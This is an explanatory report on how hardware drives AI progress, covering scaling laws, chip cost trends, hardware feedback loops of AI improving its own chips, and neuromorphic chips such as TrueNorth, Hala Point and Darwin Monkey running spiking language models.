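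AlexNet could only label photographs, so in 2012 it was weak evidence about general capability. It became important because the method kept improving with more computation and also worked for speech, games and language. Krizhevsky's team had correctly predicted that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results. Over six days, their two GTX 580 cards could have performed at most 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's language model Grok 4 (2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 300 million times as much. An Nvidia H100 is about 600 times as fast as a GTX 580, partly because it works with less precise numbers. The remaining factor of 500,000 came from using far more chips for longer.

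### The hardware lottery

Hooker's essay uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example. Researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, reinvented it in 1976 and 1988, and by 1989 were using it to train networks of the same type as AlexNet. Most of the field took about two more decades to accept deep networks as promising.

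Hooker blames much of this delay on CPUs, which pass data to and from memory through a single narrow channel. Training a network with many layers quickly filled that channel. Several companies and laboratories built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most suited the logic-based programs that then dominated AI. A few groups built chips specifically for neural networks but gave up because each new version cost too much and there were too few customers. GPUs avoided this problem because gamers were already paying for their development.

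Existing hardware may still influence which AI methods succeed. In 2019 two Google researchers described the difficulty of training capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision. These ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which were optimised for large matrix multiplications. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion models, which might prove better than today's standard language models but lack efficient hardware. By Hooker's figures, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies prefer to build for methods that already have paying users.

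A weakness of the argument, which Hooker partly concedes, is that nobody can rerun history to see how an idea would have fared on other hardware. The later success of neural networks shows that CPUs had held them back. Capsule networks may also be held back by hardware, or they may simply be worse. Neural networks had at least worked on a small scale before GPUs arrived, and in the 1990s they were already reading handwritten digits on cheques.

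Hooker also doubted that ever larger deep networks would lead to human-like intelligence, and compared the attempt to building a ladder to the moon. Since that essay appeared, developers have multiplied the training compute of the top models by about 10,000, and the models have kept improving. Developers were willing to pay for the extra compute largely because of scaling laws.

### Scaling laws

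A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how well a model will do from its size and the amount of data it learns from. The best-known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models at Google DeepMind. Their formula is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and L is the average over tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third for a finite amount of data.

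Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power must choose between a bigger model and more text. Researchers had earlier recommended using most of any increase in computing power to make the model bigger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with roughly the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text.

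Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that the published constants were wrong. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the resulting formula called for about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's own advice. Rounding in the published constants also biased the losses that the formula predicted. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again:

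L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.3478 + 2085/D^0.3658

The corrected version agrees with the advice of 20 tokens. For Chinchilla, with N = 7 × 10¹⁰ and D = 1.4 × 10¹², the calculation goes as follows:

- Training compute: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP
- Penalty for finite size: 482/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 ≈ 0.081
- Penalty for finite data: 2085/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 0.075
- Loss: 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.974

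A loss of 1.974 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing at random among e^1.974, or 7.2, equally likely tokens. Now suppose a new chip makes computation ten times cheaper, and the developer spends the saving on a bigger run. Size and data each grow by √10, or about 3.2:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.000 |
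| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 |
| Chinchilla with ten times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.921 |

The tenfold gain removes about a third of the loss that training can remove, and another tenfold gain would remove about a third of what is left. This progress is reliable, but each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before, which is why the price of computation matters so much to AI developers.

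### What a lower loss does and does not predict

Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, but it averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher averaged 60.0%. Experienced forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023 to score only 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that over a year early. The formula predicts a model's loss but not its exam scores, so researchers have to train the model and test it to find those out.

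Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, but worse in college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and questions about moral scenarios. It was also slightly worse on two reasoning tasks in another test set, one on mathematical induction and one on logical arguments. Hoffmann and colleagues found no real difference in how often the two models produced toxic text. A forecaster using only the scaling law could have predicted that Chinchilla would do better on average, but not that it would do worse in formal logic.

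*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the law predicts the loss of large training runs from small ones, and found that its errors grew with the gap in compute. If superintelligence comes from larger training runs, those runs would lie far outside the range of the fitted data. The ratio of 20 tokens to one parameter is also best only for lowering the training loss on a fixed budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

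Since 2024 developers have also relied more on post-training, in which a model that has already learned from text practises solving problems. The formula does not cover this stage. According to a 2025 article in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collection, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A better model therefore does not always need a bigger training run, although the compute used for training has risen steeply over the long term.

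### How much of the growth comes from better chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) tracks how fast the main inputs to AI are growing. For algorithms, the table uses researcher Anson Ho's best guess, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
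| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10× (probably between 2× and 50×) |

Performance per dollar is the best measure of what better chips contribute. Epoch AI estimates that it grows by 36% to 66% a year, based on the sales, prices and peak speeds of 24 kinds of chip. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. That jump is part of an ordinary upward trend, though on its own it could easily have looked like a breakthrough.

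Training compute is the money spent multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. Spending grew by a factor of 3.5 and computation per dollar by a factor of 1.49, which multiply to 5.2, close to the measured growth of 5. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about a quarter of this growth and higher spending for the rest. Epoch AI reached a similar figure by another method, for models released since 2018. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many, and they trained for 1.53 times as long. By this method, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth, more chips for about 41%, and longer training for the remaining third.

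Better chips account for an even smaller share of the growth in effective compute once algorithmic progress is counted. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, chips provide only about 10% of that growth. If it rises threefold, an estimate that many forecasts have used, they provide about 15%. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when the model's size and data stay the same, which would give chips about 19%. Ho calls the evidence for all such estimates shoddy. Few companies publish their training compute, and most studies leave out much of post-training.

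These shares probably understate how much chips matter, because the factors are not independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and could explain a gain of less than tenfold. Adding the innovations they had not tested brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest depends on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as its predecessor in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Such an algorithm helps far more in a huge run, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress needed cheap computation first. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the largest models use hundreds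 of millions of times as much.

Some of the growth in spending is itself a result of better chips. Nvidia's GB300 does about 37 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. A training run that uses $100 million worth of GB300s would have needed $3.7 billion worth of P100s, and few companies would have paid that for an experiment.

Other sources of growth may soon run short. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because beyond about nine months it makes more sense to wait for better chips and methods. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* coverage, the five biggest builders of data centres were also on track to be spending more on them by the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses bring in. If spending slows, progress will depend more on performance per dollar. Chipmakers have already made one easy improvement by moving from 32-bit numbers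 to 8-bit or even 4-bit ones, roughly doubling speed with each halving, and there is little room to go lower.

### The chips behind the leading models

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that conventional accelerators power every frontier AI product. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million of them, and Nvidia's chips provided over 66% of the total computing power. Companies seldom list all the chips used for a particular model, but their main suppliers are well known. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, and OpenAI has relied mostly on Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic said in 2025 that it uses Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Epoch AI, xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, a cluster of Nvidia GPUs in Memphis that Anthropic now uses. None of these companies is known to have trained a leading model on neuromorphic,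 optical or any other novel neural hardware.

TPUs and Trainium chips show that new hardware can compete with GPUs. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e does about two and a half times as much computation per dollar as a GB300, although the comparison favors Google because it pays its manufacturing partners' prices instead of a retail price. But TPUs succeeded by doing the same matrix arithmetic as GPUs, so developers could transfer their existing methods to them.

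Any new type of chip also has to compete with conventional chips that keep improving. At 49% a year, conventional chips become about 3.3 times as cost-effective in three years, roughly the time it takes to bring a chip to market. A prototype that is three times as cost-effective as today's GPUs would therefore be slightly less cost-effective than the GPUs on sale when it arrived. According to Epoch AI, leading AI chips are used to train frontier models for a median of only 3.9 years after their release.

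### What happens when developers get more chips or fewer

In October 2026, Google DeepMind attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, and reported no significant speed-up from AI doing AI research, according to Decrypt. But The News International reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. DeepMind did not say how much each cause contributed, and more compute can come from more chips as well as better ones. Its explanation supports the general link between computation and capability but provides little evidence about any new device.

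Restrictions on chips provide some evidence of how much AI development depends on hardware. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the rules to chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to Nvidia chips entirely. Moonshot would keep the same staff and know-how, so most of the delay would come from hardware. This is only a forecast, and Chinese companies have an interest in portraying the controls as harmful. Even if it is right, losing the best chips would slow Moonshot's development but not stop it.

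Chinese developers have done well with much less computing power. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Yet in October 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai had an openly available model that trailed the best closed models by only six to seven months on tests of hacking ability, Epoch AI found. This is partly because a company can train a small model on a larger one's answers, which takes much less computation than developing the same abilities from scratch. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching any given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold each year, so followers can soon afford to match the leaders' earlier results. Smuggled chips also help, making up about a third of China's computing power by Epoch AI's median estimate. A shortage of chips therefore seems to hurt most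 at the frontier, where developers have no stronger model to copy.

### AI that improves its own chips

So far people have made nearly all the improvements to AI chips. If AI took over this work, each improvement could help it make the next, as in Good's argument about the ultraintelligent machine. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought describe three such feedback loops. AI could improve its own software, design better chips or, more slowly, work with robots to build more chip factories. The researchers think the two hardware loops could cause an intelligence explosion even if software improvements run out, and that all three loops together could increase effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

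Whether a loop accelerates depends on how much each round of research yields. In the usual model, doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If AI does the research, the amount of research E grows in proportion to AI's efficiency:

dE/dt = k·E^r

When r is exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, so progress slows. In Epoch AI's review, estimates of r for software fall both above and below 1.

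Small versions of the chip loop already exist. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. It also sped up code used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%. Savings of that size would barely show in a trend of 49% a year.

Critics reply that the chip loop depends on factories. Suppose a new chip takes one year to design and two years to manufacture and install. An AI that designed chips instantly would shorten the cycle from three years to two, but further improvements in its design skills would save no more time. Production also depends on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of their high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Output can grow only as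 fast as the slowest supplier can expand. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill accept that the hardware loops would start gradually, but expect them to speed up as AI and robots take over more of the physical work.

Energy is another limit. Each year, leading chips become about 40% more efficient, but the amount of computing power sold grows 2.5-fold, so each year's new chips need about 1.8 times as much electricity as the previous year's. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. AI-designed chips that used less power would ease this problem, but past efficiency gains have been used for more computation.

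Data may run short before chips do. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That much compute is 26 times what Grok 4 used, an increase that would take two years at the current growth rate. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens. Developers are already adding AI-written text and problems with checkable answers to their training data, and Ho believes that better data has contributed more to recent efficiency gains than better algorithms have. These additions make the shortage less pressing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, than for subjects where it can't.

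AI progress also requires new ideas, which faster chips don't supply. Millions of AI systems doing research would have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that this could hold back progress even after AI has fully automated research. Testing ideas also takes a great deal of computing power, because many that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. Ho thinks this makes a software-only explosion less likely, though still possible, and puts the chance of improving software 100,000-fold in one year at about 15%. If Ho is right that large experiments are the bottleneck, cheaper computation would speed up the search for better methods as well as the training of bigger models, and better chips would contribute more to progress than their share of past growth suggests.

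## Digital chips built on the model of the brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while an Nvidia H100 graphics processor draws up to 700. The brain also stores information in the connections between its cells, so it doesn't have to fetch data from a separate memory as a graphics processor does. Since the 1980s engineers have tried to copy these features in neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses and usually exchange brief pulses called spikes. The largest machines built from them have over a billion artificial neurons, and their makers compare them to the brains of owls and monkeys.

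### How a spiking neuron works

A unit in an ordinary neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number every time the network runs. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over time and stays silent until the total is high enough. Most engineers use a model called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give this version of it:

v(t+1) = λ·v(t) − θ·s(t) + x(t+1)

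Here v is the neuron's stored charge, and x is the weighted input at each time step. The number λ, which is below 1, determines how much charge remains from one step to the next, and θ is the threshold. If the charge has reached θ, the neuron fires, so s is 1 and θ is subtracted from the charge. Otherwise s is 0.

Suppose λ is 0.9, θ is 1 and an input of 0.4 arrives at every step. The charge rises from 0.4 to 0.76 and then to 1.084. The neuron fires, and its next charge is 0.9 × 1.084 − 1 + 0.4, or about 0.38. If the input were only 0.05, the charge would level off at 0.5, where the leak removes as much as the input adds, and the neuron would never fire.

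This design can save energy in several ways. A spike is all or nothing, so the receiving neuron only adds the weight of the connection, without multiplying. A neuron that receives no spikes needs no computation. In Scallan's *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (2026), the Manchester researcher Oliver Rhodes explains that engineers can put processors to sleep until a spike arrives. They also store each connection's strength close to where the chip uses it, because moving data takes a lot of energy.

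The energy saving depends on how often the neurons fire. According to Pan and colleagues, an 8-bit multiplication and addition takes about 0.23 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older type of chip, and an 8-bit addition takes 0.03. If a spiking neuron needs eight spikes to convey a number that an ordinary unit sends once, the eight additions take about 0.24 picojoules, and the saving in arithmetic is gone. Neuromorphic chips are therefore best suited to signals that rarely change, such as video of an empty street.

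### From a simulated cat brain to TrueNorth

In 2008 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding a programme called SyNAPSE to build electronics resembling a mammal's brain. The electronics were meant for robots whose intelligence would increase with their number of neurons and synapses. By 2011 DARPA had awarded about $42 million to IBM and its partners and $34.5 million to a team led by HRL Laboratories.

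Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM announced in November 2009 that it had simulated 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. The simulation used a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and ran hundreds of times slower than a living brain. Many news outlets reported that IBM had simulated a cat's brain. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called the announcement a hoax and a publicity stunt. He objected that the simulated neurons were points with no branches and used only the simplest equations.

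Markram was a rival, and his project simulated only about 10,000 neurons, in far more detail. IBM had used simple neurons to find out whether a computer could handle so many at once. Neither Markram nor IBM claimed the simulation could do anything a cat can do. Their dispute was about how much biological detail a model needs, which is also a main reason estimates of the brain's computing power differ so widely.

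SyNAPSE's best-known product was IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip, which had a million neurons and 256 million synapses and used only 70 milliwatts. In IBM's main demonstration, it identified people, cyclists, cars, buses and trucks in street video. TrueNorth could not learn, so engineers trained the network on conventional computers and copied the weights to the chip. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, objected that spiking networks had never come close to the best accuracy on any task of interest. In 2016 IBM partly answered this by running image classifiers on TrueNorth that were nearly as accurate as the best conventional ones on several small datasets, at over 1,000 images a second and less than 0.3 watts. But IBM's next chip, NorthPole (2023), still had memory next to the arithmetic circuits but no longer used spikes, which suggests that the memory placement had been more useful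 than the spikes.

The University of Manchester's SpiNNaker, which reached its full size in 2018, simulates spiking neurons in software on a million small processors like those in mobile phones. Its designers wanted it to simulate up to a billion neurons in real time. One of its best-known results is a real-time simulation of about 77,000 neurons, roughly the number beneath a square millimetre of the cortex's surface. The simulation was useful to neuroscientists, but the simulated tissue did not perform a task.

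### Hala Point and Darwin Monkey

Intel announced Hala Point in April 2024 and installed it at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It holds 1,152 of the company's Loihi 2 research chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. The machine has up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel compared the machine's neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex, but said Hala Point is not intended for modelling brains.

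According to Intel, Hala Point can perform 20 quadrillion operations a second on conventional neural networks, and over 15 trillion a second per watt, which rivals or exceeds GPUs. To measure the efficiency, engineers fed random noise into an artificial network of 14,784 layers. They had removed nine-tenths of its connections, and only a tenth of its neurons were active at a time. The test measured how fast the machine calculates but not its accuracy, because the network had no task to perform. Intel also says the machine can process 380 trillion synapses a second. Even at two operations per synapse, that is less than one quadrillion operations a second, so the figure of 20 quadrillion probably includes many operations that the machine could skip because the numbers were zero.

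At the launch Intel described what Sandia planned to study, including device physics and computer architecture, but reported no results from the full machine on a practical task. Smaller systems have done specific jobs. Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* describes a robot in Singapore that combines artificial skin with vision, and a chip that can smell. That chip, an earlier Loihi, learned to recognise ten hazardous chemicals from the readings of 72 sensors. Each system was built for one purpose, so they provide little evidence of general capability.

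In August 2025 Zhejiang University in China unveiled a larger machine, Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong. Jiang (2025), in *突破性进展!国际首台,研制成功*, reports that it contains 960 Darwin 3 chips, each with over 2.35 million neurons. Together they have more than 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025) puts the machine's typical power consumption at about 2,000 watts.

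The university's team used Darwin Monkey to run a DeepSeek language model, which solved mathematical problems, reasoned and wrote text. The machine also simulated animal brains of different sizes, from a roundworm's to a macaque's. Liu and Lu (2025), in *神经拟态类脑计算机“悟空”问世*, call these simulations preliminary. Neither they nor Jiang gives test scores or speeds. DeepSeek's best-known model at the time had 671 billion parameters, over six times the machine's advertised number of synapses, so the team probably used a smaller one. The model had acquired its abilities before the team ran it on Darwin Monkey, so the demonstration shows that the machine can run a language model, but not that brain-like hardware produced the reasoning.

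The researchers hope that Darwin Monkey will be a stepping stone towards AGI, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*. The main support for this hope in the news coverage is a comparison of the computer's neuron count with a macaque's.

### Why neuron counts mislead

Darwin Monkey has fewer neurons than a macaque, which has about 6 billion. Its total is closer to the number in the macaque's cortex alone. Neuron count is also an unreliable guide to intelligence in animals. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people do, most of them in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement.

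The number of neurons a chip can simulate also depends on how simple they are. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, explain that each core of a Loihi 2 chip has a fixed amount of memory and can simulate up to 8,192 neurons. If each neuron needs more memory, the core has room for fewer. Hala Point has 140,544 cores, which at 8,192 neurons each gives 1.15 billion neurons. Intel's figure is therefore the machine's maximum.

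These neurons are also far simpler than real ones. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations of 1952 describe how charged particles flow through a neuron's membrane, but they take too much computation for a large network. The integrate-and-fire model reduces the neuron's state to a single changing number. Such simplicity does not rule out intelligence, since the units in language models are simpler still. But those models' abilities come from training, and nobody predicts their performance by comparing their number of units with an animal's number of neurons.

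Comparing chips with the human brain by number of connections gives a different result from comparing them by number of neurons. The figures for the human brain come from *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of the field by a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (one chip) | 1 million | 256 million | 256 | 0.07 W |
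| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | about 110 | up to 2,600 W |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | about 2,000 W |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | about 1,200 to 12,000 | about 20 W |

Darwin Monkey has almost twice as many neurons as Hala Point but may have fewer synapses. It has about a fortieth as many neurons as a human brain and between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth as many synapses.

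Synapses are useful only once they have the right strengths, or weights, and finding these is especially hard in a spiking network. Backpropagation relies on small changes to the weights, but in a spiking neuron a small change usually has no effect. If the threshold is 1, raising the charge from 0.70 to 0.71 doesn't produce a spike, so the training program gets no information about whether the change helped. Researchers therefore use "surrogate gradients", which means they calculate the corrections as if the neuron responded smoothly. The program also has to work backwards through every time step, because the charge at each step depends on the charge at the step before. Pan and colleagues add that with a fixed threshold, many neurons either stay silent or fire too much.

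Some neuromorphic chips, including Loihi and Darwin 3, can adjust their own connections as they run. Under one common rule, a connection grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker when the order is reversed. The chip needs only information from the two neurons involved, so the rule takes little computation to apply. But the rule doesn't account for whether the change improves the whole network's answer, and the leading language models all learned through backpropagation instead.

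### Language models on neuromorphic chips

Language models are a stricter test of these chips than recognising smells, because researchers can compare the results with conventional systems. Abreu and colleagues, a team of four that included two Intel researchers, adapted a model with 370 million parameters to run on Loihi 2. Every weight in the model's main layers is positive, negative or zero, and the nonzero weights are all the same size, so the chip can add or subtract inputs instead of multiplying them. The model also replaces attention, the part of a standard language model that draws on all the earlier text, with a running summary of fixed size. Two of the four researchers had already developed the model with other colleagues and trained it on GPUs.

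The model has 24 blocks of layers, each on its own chip. The table compares the speed and energy use of this setup with those of conventional chips when generating text for a single user. The Jetson Orin Nano is a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| 370 million parameters, 24 Loihi 2 chips | 41.5 | 0.4 |
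| Llama-type, 400 million, Jetson Orin Nano | 13 to 15 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Same model as on Loihi 2, one H100 | 13 to 14 | about 10 |
| Standard design, 370 million, one H100 | 21 to 23 | 5.5 to 8.2 |

Loihi 2 was nearly three times as fast as the Jetson and used about half the energy. The comparison is imperfect, because the Jetson ran a different model with more precise numbers. Loihi 2's advantage over the H100 was larger but is less informative, because an H100 is built to work on many tokens at once and here it was producing one at a time. On a 16,000-token prompt, which it can process in parallel, the H100 was almost 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and used a quarter of the energy per token.

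A data centre gets a similar benefit by serving many users together. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token for a batch of b users as roughly (m·b + k)/b, where k is the energy for loading the model's weights and m is the extra energy for each user. If nearly all of the H100's 10 joules were used to load weights and for other fixed overheads, sharing that energy among 100 users would bring the energy per token close to 0.1 joules, below Loihi 2's figure. The neuromorphic chip's advantage is therefore greatest in a device with one user, such as a robot or a phone.

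The model was weak, averaging 39.6% on six sets of multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would get about 33%. Qwen2, a conventional model with 500 million parameters, averaged 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues found that their changes for Loihi 2 did not reduce accuracy, so the low score is due more to the model and its training than to the chip.

Scaling up could also be difficult. The team had estimated from single-chip tests that the model would use 0.059 joules per token, but the 24-chip system used about seven times as much. They expect further work to close much of this gap. The layers that convert words to numbers and back were not yet on the chips and would need about seven more. The 370-million-parameter model would then take 31 chips, and at that ratio all of Hala Point would hold a model of about 14 billion parameters. This is a useful size, but far smaller than the leading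 models.

The SpikingBrain project at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has built much larger models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, though not on neuromorphic chips. Pan and colleagues made them by converting Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. They report that this took about 2% of the data needed to train such a model from scratch. But Alibaba had already trained Qwen on 18 trillion tokens, and the new models retained most of its knowledge. On MMLU, the exam questions used to compare Chinchilla with Gopher, the smaller model scored 65.8% and Qwen scored 74.2%.

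SpikingBrain-7B began answering a million-token prompt 26.5 times as fast as Qwen did on the same Nvidia GPUs. For four million tokens, the researchers extrapolated a speed-up of over 100 times. These gains come from the model's form of attention, not from its spikes. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the work in standard attention but only doubles it in SpikingBrain-7B.

The project's spiking neurons are designed to avoid the training problems. They have no leak, their threshold adapts to the signal, and they convert each value into a whole number of spikes in a single step. A GPU can treat that number as an ordinary integer, while a neuromorphic chip could send it as spikes. The neurons averaged 1.13 spikes per value. At 0.03 picojoules per addition, this comes to about 0.034 picojoules per value, 85% less than 8-bit arithmetic and 98% less than 16-bit. Pan and colleagues calculated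 these savings under idealised assumptions and did not measure them on a chip.

The calculation also covers only arithmetic. A chip can avoid fetching weights only for channels with no spikes, which made up 18.4% of channels. Suppose that fetching weights takes 80% of a chip's energy and 8-bit arithmetic takes the other 20%. The total saving would then be 0.8 × 18.4% + 0.2 × 85%, or about 32%. A design that keeps the weights beside the arithmetic circuits could save more, but it would need enough memory on the chip to hold billions of weights.

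A later model supports a more modest estimate. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on Nvidia A100 GPUs and kept over 95% of its average score on general tests. In a simulation of neuromorphic hardware, spikes reduced power by 46% to 48% compared with 8-bit arithmetic. Halving the power would still be valuable, but conventional chips achieve the same in about two years if their energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year.

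All of these language models were trained on GPUs, and the neuromorphic hardware, real or simulated, only ran the trained models. Such hardware could therefore make AI cheaper to use but would do little to make the largest training runs affordable sooner. The exception is post-training, which requires a model to write huge numbers of answers. Neuromorphic chips would make that stage cheaper if they could run large models for many users at once.

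### The case that neuromorphic researchers make

Many researchers in the field have more modest aims than competing with GPUs in data centres. *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 roadmap in Nature by Dhireesha Kudithipudi and colleagues, emphasises uses where size, weight and power are limited. It also calls for shared software, because without it every new chip needs its own programming methods. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hope to move AI from computers that use a lot of energy to very low-power chips in glasses and smartphones. These products would be useful, but they don't depend on progress towards superintelligence or contribute much to it.

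Olin-Ammentorp makes a more ambitious case, starting by questioning the usual argument about the brain's 20 watts. A person speaks about 200 words a minute, so the brain uses about 6 joules per word. Language models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 use less than that when they serve many users at once. The brain's efficiency per operation is also within reach. He estimates it at 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt, and Intel's figure for Hala Point falls within this range. On this evidence, AI has more important things to learn from the brain than how to do arithmetic with less energy, which GPU makers are already working hard on.

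He would rather see the field work on learning and memory. A trained language model stays fixed, while a person can use new information immediately and remember it for years. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so a machine that could do this well would gain a new ability as well as use less electricity. Intel expects research on Hala Point to help language models learn continuously, but this has not yet been shown. According to Fellous and colleagues, attempts to make language models learn continuously have damaged what the models learned in their original training.

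Low-power chips alone don't solve that problem, because solving it requires a learning rule that adds new knowledge without erasing the old. Researchers can look for such a rule on ordinary GPUs.

Companies are still interested in brain-like chips in the longer term. Peddie (2026) reports in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years developing a new chip modelled on the brain, possibly a neuromorphic one. If current trends continue, conventional chips will be over 50 times as cost-effective in ten years as they are today.

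Memory may be the hardest part. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the largest of 170 AI chips he compared. Chips such as Loihi 2 store their weights in SRAM, a fast memory that uses six transistors for each bit and has barely shrunk in recent generations of chips. This is one reason even a small language model needs dozens of Loihi 2 chips. To fit far more memory beside the arithmetic circuits, engineers would need a much smaller way to store each connection. One candidate is the memristor, a component whose electrical resistance can hold the connection's strength.

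## Memristors and artificial neurons in single devices

A memristor is a resistor whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, and it keeps its resistance when the power goes off. The circuit theorist Leon Chua predicted such a component in 1971. HP Labs built one in 2008 from a thin film of titanium dioxide, as *Mapping the BCPNN Learning Rule to a Memristor Model* describes. Part of the film contained charged impurities, and applying a voltage moved them, changing how much of the film conducted well.

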